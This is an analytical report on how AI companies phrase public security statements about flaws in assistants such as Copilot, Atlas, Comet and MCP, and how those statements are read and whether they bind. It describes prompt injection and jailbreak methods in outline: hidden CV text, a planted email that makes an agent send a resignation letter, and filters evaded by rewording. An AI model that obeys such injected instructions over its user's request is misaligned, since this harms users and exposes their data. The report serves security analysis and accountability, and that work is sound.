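# Public security statements by AI companies: what they promise, how they are read and whether they bind

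## What a security statement is, and the rules it meets

A security statement is anything a company says publicly about how secure its product is or how it is handling a flaw. AI companies often make these statements in launch posts for new assistants, notices that a bug has been fixed, and short emails from spokespeople to reporters. Some statements include a fact that an outsider could check, such as the date of a fix, while others express little more than an attitude.

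Most people who use these products cannot inspect them, so they depend heavily on what the maker tells them. Security practice and law both help determine what people come to expect from security statements and who, if anyone, can hold a company to them. Security practice has its own vocabulary and customs about who announces what.

### Vulnerabilities, prompt injections and jailbreaks

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a product break its own security rules. For example, a library's website might be meant to show each reader only her own past loans, but a mistake in the code also shows them to any other reader who asks. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the rulebook for the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, define the term more formally. Their definition covers weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality,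 integrity or availability, and also conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the maker sets the security policy, a company's promises about its product help determine whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability. If the library had announced that loan histories were open to all, showing them to other readers would not be a flaw.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads, so that it acts on them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model follows the instruction. A language model takes in the developer's instructions, the user's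 request and the document as one run of text, and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer from all of it. Nothing in that process separates commands from material, so developers can train a model to tell them apart most of the time but cannot guarantee that it will.

In SQL injection, an attacker exploits a similar confusion in databases by typing commands into an ordinary form field. Developers could fix this because a database engine can treat whatever a visitor types only as data. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix, and he warns readers about any product whose seller claims to "stop" it.

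A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its maker has trained or set it to refuse. For example, an AI homework tutor may refuse to write a pupil's essay, but write it when the pupil asks for a scene in which a character reads the finished essay aloud. Here the pupil who types the request also receives the forbidden text, and nobody else's data leaks.

Researchers disagree about whether flaws peculiar to AI belong in the same category as the library's coding mistake. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes two positions. The first is that AI flaws need separate policies because they exploit rules that a model inferred from data and no programmer wrote. The second is that the mechanism doesn't matter, so any command that leaks private data is a vulnerability. A company that takes the second view has good reason to accept a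 report of a prompt injection that exposes someone's email and to reject a report of a jailbroken tutor. Vendors' policies do exclude jailbreaks more readily than leaks.

### From private report to press reply

A company's first public statement about a flaw is usually a page, published before anyone has found the flaw, that tells researchers where to send reports and which ones the company will accept. Piao and colleagues sort these pages into bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports; vulnerability disclosure policies, which set out scope and rules; and bare security contacts, often just an email address with a few lines of text.

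In December 2025 Varonis, a data-security firm, privately told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot Personal, the free consumer version of the assistant. *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (Kantra, 2026) reported that a single click on a crafted link could give an attacker a user's email, calendar and chat history. Telling the vendor first, and publishing after a fix or an agreed time, is called coordinated disclosure. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper proposing a reporting system for AI flaws, the practice developed over three decades, and US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must now have a disclosure policy. Elsewhere, disclosure is mostly governed by custom. The CVE Program requires no particular policy and only lists common elements, including an embargo during which the finder stays quiet while the vendor prepares a fix. Researchers and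 software companies have argued for years over how long the embargo should last.

The vendor then decides privately whether the report describes a vulnerability. If its staff think the product is working as intended, they send the researcher a by-design response, which says that the behaviour is expected or that it falls outside the threat model, the set of attacks the vendor has undertaken to defend against. The response is private until the researcher publishes it, but researchers do this often enough that a sensible vendor writes it with the public in mind.

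If the vendor agrees that there is a vulnerability, the flaw may get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. The CVE programme authorises several kinds of organisation to assign numbers. Many are vendors that number flaws in their own products, as Microsoft did here. The current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, give the first chance to assign a number to the organisation with the most fitting remit, often the vendor. Once a flaw is public, if the vendor declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct someone else to number it. While the flaw is still private, a researcher who disagrees with the vendor has to go through a dispute procedure.

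Under these rules, a vendor may not refuse a number solely because the technology is AI. The rules also say that merely getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly built. A company could plausibly read that as covering filters that try to spot injected instructions, which David C regards as easy to evade by rewording. The rules leave this to the vendor's judgment, at least initially.

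Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so the company can fix a flaw without asking customers to install anything, and without anyone outside knowing that the flaw existed. heise's *AI assistant* describes a case in which a researcher named Korman reported that a Copilot error could falsify access logs, the records of who has opened which file. Microsoft accepted the report. Six days after he sent it, by his account, the company had apparently fixed the error without saying so, contrary to its own published description of how it handles reports. The CVE rules recommend, but do not require, disclosure where a flaw could cause significant harm, or where people outside the company need to act or assess their risk.

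Microsoft did publish an advisory, a formal notice about a vulnerability and its remedy, for the Varonis flaw. It issued the advisory with CVE-2026-24301 on 18 August 2026, the day Kantra gives for the final fix. Microsoft wrote that the flaw had "already been fully mitigated", that users had nothing to do, and that it was publishing the entry for transparency. This is a patch claim, a statement that a particular flaw has been fixed. The company rated the flaw Critical on its own severity scale and 8.8 out of 10 on the industry's common scale, where 8.8 counts only as High. It credited three people: one at Varonis, one at Microsoft, and one with no listed employer.

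A customer who read only the advisory would learn that Copilot had an "information disclosure" problem that was now fixed, but not which data an attacker could have reached or that about eight months had passed since Varonis sent its report. Those two facts became public through the researchers and the press. Microsoft also entered "Exploited: No", whereas the researchers, as Kantra relays it, said more carefully that they had found no evidence of exploitation before the fix. Outsiders can do little to check Microsoft's answer, because Microsoft runs the service and holds its records.

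TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a chain of three vulnerabilities under that one CVE. The current rules recommend separate numbers for flaws that a vendor could fix independently, and a single number for conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination. Nobody outside Microsoft can easily tell which applied here. Since one CVE may cover more flaws than another, a company's CVE count is an imprecise measure of how many flaws it has had.

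The press reply came last. Microsoft told the trade publication Dark Reading that the flaw did not affect enterprise customers and that no customer needed to act, according to Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog. The first claim reassured enterprise customers, whom the advisory did not mention.

Even if the patch claim was accurate, it covered only one numbered flaw. Varonis had by then found three Copilot flaws in 2026 that, in Kantra's account, all relied on getting the assistant to treat an attacker's hidden instructions as the user's own. "Fully mitigated" can be true of one catalogue entry without meaning that Copilot no longer has this kind of problem. Readers who assume it does mean that will not always find a correction in the catalogue, because when a fix turns out to be incomplete, the rules allow the vendor to open a new entry for what remains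 or keep using the old one.

### Who reads the statements, and where

Microsoft's separate reassurance for enterprises is typical, because companies write for several audiences that want different things. Users want to know whether they are safe and whether they need to do anything. Business customers must decide whether to turn a feature off, and may owe their own customers an explanation. Researchers look for signs that the company understood their report, and investors look for anything that could cost money. Regulators may later compare any of these statements with the company's internal records.

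Companies publish security statements in different places for different readers. Launch posts and standing security pages address the public and tend to describe intentions and safeguards. Advisories follow a fixed format for security staff. Terms of service are contracts that users accept, usually without reading them. In securities filings, listed companies tell investors about their main risks. Product documentation can also vary by audience. Microsoft (2026), for example, publishes a "Transparency Note" on Copilot for individuals and a separate "application card" on Copilot for organisations.

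A security statement can be public, or nearly so, and still fail to reach the people it concerns. In early 2026 a bug led the workplace version of Microsoft's Copilot to process emails that customers had marked as off limits. Microsoft sent business customers a service alert on 3 February, but it went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer reported it, according to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. Microsoft then addressed a wider readership through Fox News. A spokesperson said that the company had fixed the issue, which "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". With this, the spokesperson addressed the fear that a stranger had read the mail. Companies that had applied confidentiality labels to keep software away from certain messages had a different complaint, which the spokesperson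 met by conceding that the behaviour fell short of the "intended Copilot experience".

Other texts address every audience at once. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a browser in which an AI agent can click and type on the user's behalf. For researchers, it describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses. In one attack, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. For users, it recommends staying logged out of sites where possible and reading confirmation requests carefully. The post also contains a risk warning, which is a statement that a danger remains and may not be removable. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But its stated goal is that people should be able to trust the agent as they would a highly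 competent, security-aware colleague, so the post could support either a cautious or a hopeful reading.

### What could make a statement binding

Several bodies of law, and one force outside the law, could make a company answer for what it has said.

The most direct rule is the law against deception. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, can act against a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Such cases often end in a consent order, a binding settlement in which the company agrees to specific duties without admitting it broke the law.

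Contract law helps a customer who can show that a security promise formed part of the bargain. Companies try to prevent this through the wording of their statements. Microsoft's Copilot advisory contains both the patch claim and a notice that the information is provided "as is" without warranty of any kind and that the company accepts no liability for damages. Microsoft acknowledges in the notice that some states do not allow all such exclusions.

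Under securities law, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement that affected the price of their shares, and public authorities can bring cases too. Defendants often reply that the statement was puffery, which means praise or assurance too vague for a court to treat as a factual claim anyone would rely on.

Under product liability law, a maker may have to compensate people injured by its defective product, whatever it said about the product beforehand. But a warning it gave or left out can affect whether the product counts as defective. Courts and legislatures have not settled how far this law applies to software.

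A legislature can also regulate security statements directly, by requiring companies to publish an account of their security or safety practices or by penalising false accounts. These duties apply whether or not any customer relied on the statement.

Reputation can put pressure on a company without a court, because customers can leave and researchers who feel badly treated can publish sooner or in harsher terms. This works only if somebody remembers the last statement when the next flaw appears, and researchers are among those who do. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) disclosed in *ReLeak* three more ways to extract data from the workplace version of Copilot without any click by the victim. The paper's subtitle, "One Year After EchoLeak", refers to an earlier Copilot flaw.

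## What AI companies say when a flaw is reported

Most replies to a reported flaw are short and made up of a few kinds of sentence. This invented reply contains several of them: "We take security seriously. The issue has been fixed and no customers were affected. We are always working to make our models more robust while keeping them useful."

The first sentence is an effort statement, one that describes continuing work or priority with no measurable result. The second contains a patch claim, "the issue has been fixed", and a claim about harm, "no customers were affected". These need different evidence, because an engineer can test the fix by repeating the attack, but someone has to search old records to find out whether anyone used the flaw earlier. The third sentence starts as another effort statement and ends as a balance statement, which presents the remaining risk as unavoidable if the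 product is to stay useful. The invented company accepts that there was a flaw, so it doesn't need a by-design response, and it gives no risk warning.

Sorting sentences this way helps a reader see what would prove each one wrong and who could check. It can't show whether a sentence is true or how customers understood it. OpenAI's replies from 2025 and 2026 include nearly every kind of sentence, but they are a poor guide to how often Google, Meta or Perplexity use each kind.

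### Patch claims

A company's claim to have fixed a flaw is false if the same attack still works after the date of the fix. OpenAI often gives that date to the researchers, who then publish it. In September 2025 the security firm Radware disclosed a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that can read a user's Gmail with permission. OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed the flaw on 3 September, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). The security news site The Hacker News gives fix dates for two flaws in 2026. On 20 February OpenAI fixed a flaw found by the firm Check Point that leaked ChatGPT conversations. By 8 June it had also fixed AgentForger, a flaw that let a phishing link set up a rogue AI agent inside a victim's organisation. The public learned of the leak 38 days after the fix and of AgentForger 46 days after.

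The researcher who found a flaw is usually the outsider best placed to check the fix, because she can rerun her attack. If the flaw was an ordinary coding mistake, a failed rerun is good evidence that the fix works. It is weaker evidence for prompt injection, because the vendor may have trained the model to resist only her wording, and a reworded instruction could still succeed.

Vendors also fix some reported flaws and leave others. In November 2025 the firm Tenable described seven weaknesses in ChatGPT, and The Hacker News reported that OpenAI had addressed "some of them". A user who read only that report could not know which weaknesses remained.

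### Claims about harm

"No customers were affected" is a claim about everything that happened while the flaw existed. Companies more often write that they found no evidence of harm, which describes only the result of their own search. That can be true even if customers were harmed, because the company may have kept too few records or searched the wrong ones. The Copilot error that Korman reported could falsify access logs, so searching those logs would provide very little evidence that no one was harmed.

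Press reports easily lose the difference between the two claims. On 31 March 2026 attackers tampered with Axios, a software library that many developers use, including OpenAI's. VOI's *OpenAI Reveals Security Gap, But Ensures User Data is Safe* quotes the company as saying "There is no evidence that user data was accessed". The headline's claim that user data is safe is much stronger than the company's statement.

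Something similar happened in May, when an attack on another library, TanStack, reached two OpenAI employees' devices. Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026) reported that the company had found no evidence of access to user data. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI said that no user data had been compromised. OpenAI may have used both wordings, but only the second rules out a compromise. The company also admitted that the attackers had taken a limited amount of credential material, the secrets that software uses to log in, from its code repositories.

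A company can also say whose systems failed. In November 2025 an attacker exported customer data from Mixpanel, a firm that OpenAI used for web analytics. OpenAI told its users, "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems." It said that chats, passwords and payment details, among other data, were safe, but that the attacker had obtained limited data about some users of its API, the service through which developers build on its models. The statement about OpenAI's systems could therefore be accurate even though the attacker had taken data about some OpenAI customers.

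As with Microsoft's "Exploited: No", outsiders can rarely test these claims without the company's logs, and even a politician may not get those by asking. On 10 August 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI about several security incidents involving its models and asked for logs. OpenAI answered on 31 August, but two days later Casar (2026) called the answer "insufficient" and complained that the company had not released the logs. A regulator or court with the power to compel documents could obtain more.

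### OpenAI's reply to Hacktron

On 25 July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal code repository, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. They began with a flaw in Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's public help forum. A second flaw, in OpenAI's own login system, let them take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. They proposed one harmless code change to prove they had access, then stopped.

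*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), published on 13 September, includes a timeline with the company's replies. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49 UTC on the day of the report, roughly 14 hours after the first submission. On 1 September it paid the researchers $6,500 and wrote that testing the forum "was explicitly excluded from our bug bounty program" and that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse".

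OpenAI's patch claim is precise about time, and the researchers could test it, but it covers only the login flaw. Discourse fixed the forum software separately and published its own advisory on 28 July. Some reporters distinguished between the two fixes. Bradbury (2026), for example, wrote in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that OpenAI had fixed "its part of the problem". Others did not, including Сизов (2026), whose Ukrainian news report *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* relayed OpenAI as saying that it had resolved the problems Hacktron found.

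The Hacker News noted that by 19 September OpenAI had still not publicly described the login flaw, although Discourse had described its own. *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (OffSeq, 2026) gives a few more details, but it is an AI-written summary of a report in the trade publication SecurityWeek, so they need some caution. According to the summary, OpenAI reduced what its login tokens allowed and cancelled the affected ones. OpenAI's review found "limited read access" to data about private repositories and no confirmed access to Slack messages. This claim about harm apparently describes what the researchers reached, not whether anyone else had used the same route before them, which is arguably more important for forum users. rootxharsh and colleagues write that anyone who logged in to the forum before the fix could have lost control of their ChatGPT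 account.

OpenAI's comment about the award doesn't fit neatly into any of the usual kinds of response. It resembles a by-design response because it relies on a boundary the company had set in advance. But OpenAI used the boundary only to limit what it rewarded, and it still fixed its own flaw. The company has an understandable reason to discourage people from breaking into software that another organisation maintains. However, the forum was the way in, and a criminal would have ignored the exclusion.

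### By-design responses

When a company says a reported flaw is by design, it is usually both describing what the product did and judging that this isn't a vulnerability. Sometimes both sides agree on the facts and disagree only about the judgment, as when Anthropic called reported behaviour in its Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, "expected". Outsiders can compare that judgment with the company's published policy and product documentation, and the response is hard to defend if the documentation promises the opposite.

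In other cases the company and the researcher disagree about what happened. In May 2025 a researcher who writes as requilence sent an OpenAI model a recording of speech and got back financial details that seemed to belong to somebody else. He reported this on 29 May and received an automated acknowledgement. He wrote again on 10 June, got no reply from a person, and published a warning on 15 July. OpenAI then replied that the model had in effect received no input and had made the text up. The company added that anyone could see the same behaviour by running an open-source model on an empty prompt.

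This reply was unusually good in one respect, because OpenAI told readers how to test its explanation. requilence (2025) accepted the explanation and apologised for his first account. He noted that the amounts in the text were suspiciously round and didn't match public filings. The reply was late, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had taken a while.

A similar report can turn out to be right. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes telling OpenAI that ChatGPT had exposed another user's health and personal data. After a reopening, his reports received the highest priority rating and $2,000, and the bounty site Bugcrowd lists the flaw as accepted and fixed. Uzonyi uses the term "hallucination–breach ambiguity" for the problem that a user who sees a stranger's details often cannot tell whether the model invented them. The user mostly has to rely on the answer of the company, which can compare the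 text with its stored data.

### Effort statements and balance statements

OpenAI gave reporters the date of the Gmail fix and a statement about its efforts to improve safety. A spokesperson said that the safety of its models was important to the company and that it was continually improving its standards, Insurance Journal reported. The spokesperson added that researchers often test such systems and that "we welcome their research as it helps us improve", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*.

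Statements about how hard a company is working on security are hard to prove false. Another flaw would not disprove them, since a company can work hard on security and still ship mistakes. Internal records might, if they showed that the work had stopped or never started, but only employees, regulators and courts are likely to see those. Some statements about effort are more specific. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had given every user of its Atlas browser a version of the agent trained against newly found attacks. That would be false if some users never received the new version, but even if true, it does not show how much safer that version was.

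In a balance statement in the same post, OpenAI conceded that a more capable agent gives attackers more openings and said that being "clear-eyed about that tradeoff" was part of its responsibility. Such a statement makes two claims. The first is that more safety would make the agent less useful. Researchers could test this by measuring successful attacks and completed tasks before and after adding a new defence. If attacks fell and the agent worked just as well, the claim would be wrong for that defence. The second claim is that the company has struck the right balance, which no measurement can settle.

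Independent experts accept the first proposition more readily than the second. Srini Devadas, a computer scientist at MIT, told Fortune that an assistant needs access to people's data and privileges to be useful, and that an attacker who tricks it has in effect tricked its user (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said in response to the December post that it was reasonable to doubt that "the tradeoff makes sense for everyday users right now" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

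By June 2026 OpenAI was offering personal accounts an optional Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's connections to the web and other services so that a successful prompt injection has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI said the protection comes "at the expense of disabling or limiting some useful features", as quoted by The Hacker News. This was more concrete than its December statement, which had mentioned a trade-off in general terms, because it told users roughly what they would lose. It also let them choose, and someone who handles medical records can reasonably choose differently from someone planning a holiday.

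Both statements concern prompt injection. In a reply about a jailbreak, "useful" would mean something else, because a model trained to refuse a larger share of dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. The last sentence of the invented reply could refer to either problem, so a customer would have to guess which kind of usefulness the company was protecting.

### The Atlas statements of 2025

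OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the launch post contained little about prompt injection and mostly referred readers to a July document about an earlier agent. The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, answered at length on X. Willison (2025) reproduces most of the answer, with his own comments, in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Nolan reports that when Fortune asked OpenAI for comment, the company pointed to Stuckey's post.

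Stuckey's long-term goal was for people to be able to trust the agent with their browser as they would their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend". He listed the work OpenAI had done, including extensive red-teaming, in which testers attack a product to find its weaknesses. He then warned that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that adversaries would spend significant time and resources attacking the agent.

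No attack on Atlas could make the goal false, because it doesn't describe how safe the browser was in October 2025. A hurried reader might still think it does. Willison objected to the comparison with a trusted friend. He would let such a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust, and an AI system faces none.

Stuckey also made claims that users could test. He wrote that on sensitive sites, a feature called Watch Mode would require the user to keep the tab active, and the agent would pause if the user moved away. Willison tried GitHub and an online bank, and on both sites Atlas continued after he switched to another application. This doesn't quite refute Stuckey, because the passages Willison quotes don't list which sites count as sensitive. But one person was able to raise a serious doubt about the claim in a few minutes,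 which would have been impossible with a phrase as vague as "very thoughtfully researching and mitigating".

OpenAI gave a stronger warning in a longer post on hardening Atlas, published on 22 December. In October it had called prompt injection unsolved, and it now expected the problem to remain so to some degree. Its stated goal changed less, from an agent that users could trust like their "most competent, trustworthy" colleague to one they could trust like a "highly competent" colleague. OpenAI also wrote that the nature of prompt injection made "deterministic security guarantees challenging", meaning that it could make successful attacks less likely but could hardly promise to prevent them all.

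The December warning is a prediction, and a general defence against prompt injection would prove it wrong. That error would probably do customers little harm. A warning like this is more likely to mislead by being vague, because users who read that some risk will always remain still do not know how large it is.

OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading. It argues that people can learn to be more careful about scams, which exploit human inattention and trust, but that OpenAI has to find a technical fix for prompt injection because it exploits the way language models work. On this view, OpenAI's comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that people should tolerate agents that fall for tricks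 because humans do too.

OpenAI can partly answer this objection, because in its comparison the agent is the one being tricked, and most of the post describes the company's own work on training the agent to resist. The objection applies more strongly to the safety advice at the end, which also tells users to avoid broad instructions, such as asking the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. Willison had already called making users responsible for security in this way an "unfair burden" when Stuckey gave similar advice in October. Stuckey had compared the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when people had to learn safer habits. Willison doubted that most people ever did, and thought mobile platforms had been much more successful because they tightly restrict what software can do.

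There is still a good case for the warning. It agrees with what independent experts were saying. George Chalhoub of University College London had told Nolan in October that some risk would always remain, and David C took a similar view. The warning also gives users a reason to keep the agent away from their bank account, which a statement that security is a priority does not. Willison remained sceptical of browser agents but was glad that OpenAI's security chief had openly called the problem unsolved. The warning becomes a problem if OpenAI treats it as a substitute for limiting what the agent can do.

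### Measured rates and adjectives

OpenAI gave no attack rate in the December post. It wrote that its cycle of finding attacks and retraining the agent could make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly" and "materially" reduce the risk. When a reporter asked whether successful attacks had measurably fallen after the update, a spokesperson declined to say. The Decoder reports one specific result. The updated agent now notices the planted email that had made it send a resignation letter, and asks the user what to do. This is encouraging for that email, but it doesn't show how the agent handles new ones, which OpenAI's automated attacker was built to produce.

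Anthropic had recently been more forthcoming. According to The Decoder, the company showed that targeted prompt attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, then its most powerful model, more than three times in ten. The publication used this figure to argue that such agents were unfit for handling transactions. Though unflattering, the figure is useful to customers, who can compare it with the next model's result or decide that the agent should not handle payments.

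A rate also needs explanation, above all of how many tries the attacker gets. If a planted instruction works once in a hundred attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is why Willison writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade". A company that published only the one-in-a-hundred figure would be telling the truth, but many readers would underestimate the risk.

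In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an internal model that it uses to search for prompt injections. In a passage quoted by The Hacker News, the company wrote that its previous models "are highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red's attacks and that training against GPT-Red had made GPT-5.6 "much more robust". The statement includes no figure, but it is blunter than anything in the Atlas posts. OpenAI made it while presenting the more robust successor, several months after telling Atlas users that their agent was getting harder to attack.

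## What happened after the statements: six case records

A company's reply to a reported flaw usually has a date, and so do the retests, catalogue entries and corrections that follow. Comparing these records can show whether a fix held, how long customers were unaware of a flaw, and whether the company later changed its account. The six cases run from January 2025 to November 2026. They begin with Microsoft, which largely followed the ordinary software process, and end with OpenAI, whose agents attacked another company and whose critics dispute how much it told the public.

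### Microsoft and EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a startup, found that an attacker could extract sensitive data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant, just by sending a user an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft privately. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) gives the later dates, mostly from Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, but further problems emerged in May. Aim waited until the fix was complete and published its research on 11 June.

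Microsoft's spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the flaw "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted", and said that customers did not need to take any action. A CVE entry appeared the same day with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the full record, shows that Microsoft supplied the entry itself and marked the product as running only on its own servers. Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing the flaw instead of fixing it silently.

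According to the entry's one-sentence description, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), an "AI command injection" allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. Customers had to learn from Aim and the press that one email was enough for an attack and that the fix had taken five months. The Hacker News also wrote that there was no evidence of malicious use, a weaker claim than the spokesperson's.

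Gruss called five months "on the (very) high side", but he also gave Microsoft's best defence, which is that this type of flaw was new and it took time to find the right teams inside the company and explain the problem to them. Microsoft's silence in the meantime is harder to judge. Customers were using an assistant with a critical flaw and had no chance to switch it off. But an announcement in February would have alerted attackers before Microsoft had a fix, which coordinated disclosure exists largely to avoid.

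Aim was satisfied enough with the final fix to publish. However, Gruss warned that a lasting solution would need either agents that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data or special controls around each agent.

### Perplexity and Brave's retests

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can act on websites for its user. Before the launch, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the assistant. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. Perplexity therefore knew about this kind of weakness before releasing Comet to the public.

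On 25 July 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported to Perplexity that instructions hidden in a web page could make the assistant in its Comet browser hand over access to a user's account. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, lists what followed. Perplexity acknowledged the report and put in a first fix on 27 July. Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. On 11 August it gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication, and on 13 August its final test before publication suggested the flaw was gone. Brave published on 20 August. It then tested again and added an update to its post, saying that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here".

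According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications said, "This vulnerability is fixed", and added that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it. Brave's test of 13 August supports that claim for the attack Brave demonstrated, but Brave's update contradicts it if "this vulnerability" means the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in hidden text on web pages. Most users would probably have understood the statement in that broader sense. Perplexity may have made the statement before learning of the update.

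Perplexity produced its first fix in two days and Microsoft took about three months, but neither first fix was enough. More surprisingly, Brave's retest on 13 August passed a fix to Comet that turned out to be incomplete, even though Brave had a commercial reason to find fault with Comet. Even a motivated rival can therefore miss part of a prompt injection flaw when retesting.

In October Brave showed that Comet would also follow instructions hidden in screenshots. Willison quotes its conclusion that prompt injection was "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". Brave was building an agent of its own, so the conclusion applied to its own work too. On 22 October Perplexity's security team published a post that called malicious prompt injection unsolved, and Dane Stuckey said much the same about OpenAI's Atlas. Perplexity's warning is compatible with its earlier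 claim to have patched Comet, but it came about two months later and would have been more useful to users in August.

### Anthropic and the Model Context Protocol

The security firm OX Security found that software built on Anthropic's Model Context Protocol could run an outsider's commands on its host machine. OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes from OX's findings. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how the protocol worked and that "this design does represent a secure default".

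OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April, states that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", declined to change the protocol's architecture and did not object to publication. After OX's first report, Anthropic had revised its security guidance to advise developers to use the adapters in question with caution.

Nearly everything the public knows about Anthropic's position comes from OX. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* noted that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had put on the record, and that the company had issued no public statement. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes a longer reply to OX, in which Anthropic said there was no valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That reply probably concerns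 coding assistants, not the protocol, since OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* explains that makers of coding assistants reject such reports when the user has approved an edit to a settings file. ITPro's readers could easily conclude that user consent was Anthropic's answer to the whole complaint.

Other details changed as the story spread. OX's April page lists ten CVE entries for products built on the protocol, with three marked as patched, one as carrying a warning and six only as reported. SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* said that the research had led to more than ten patched vulnerabilities. OX's page also mistakenly gives two products the same CVE number, though its advisory has a different number for one of them.

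Anthropic's best defence is that the commands come from a product's settings, and the product's developer decides who may change those settings. Smimite argues in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the flaw lies in applications that accept settings from untrusted sources, and that calling it the core of the protocol is "a little generous". His company makes software that uses the protocol, and he checked that software against OX's findings. SecurityWeek thought it fair to hold developers responsible for what they build, and noted that GitHub's installation had withstood OX's tests. The makers of LangChain, FastMCP and Cursor gave OX much the same answer as Anthropic. Their agreement is some evidence that the answer is reasonable, although giving that answer also spares each of them the work of a fix.

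OX replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that Anthropic could protect all of them at once by changing the official code. Its most persuasive example is Flowise, a tool whose makers had restricted which commands it would run, as Anthropic expects developers to do. OX got past the restriction anyway. flyingpenguin, whose author offers a competing product, treats this as proof that the design is at fault. But one of the changes OX wanted from Anthropic was a list of permitted commands, which Flowise already had. Anthropic's list would have had to be considerably better for OX's proposal to work.

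There is also some doubt about who should have made the change. Anthropic gave the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX made contact, but OX and most reporters still described Anthropic as its maintainer. According to its documentation, the Model Context Protocol project accepts reports of flaws in the protocol itself, except for a list of intentional behaviours. The documentation also states that the local connection at issue "is not a sandbox", meaning that it does not isolate the programs it starts, and that anyone who needs isolation must arrange it. Such explicit documentation makes it easier to defend the response that the behaviour is by design.

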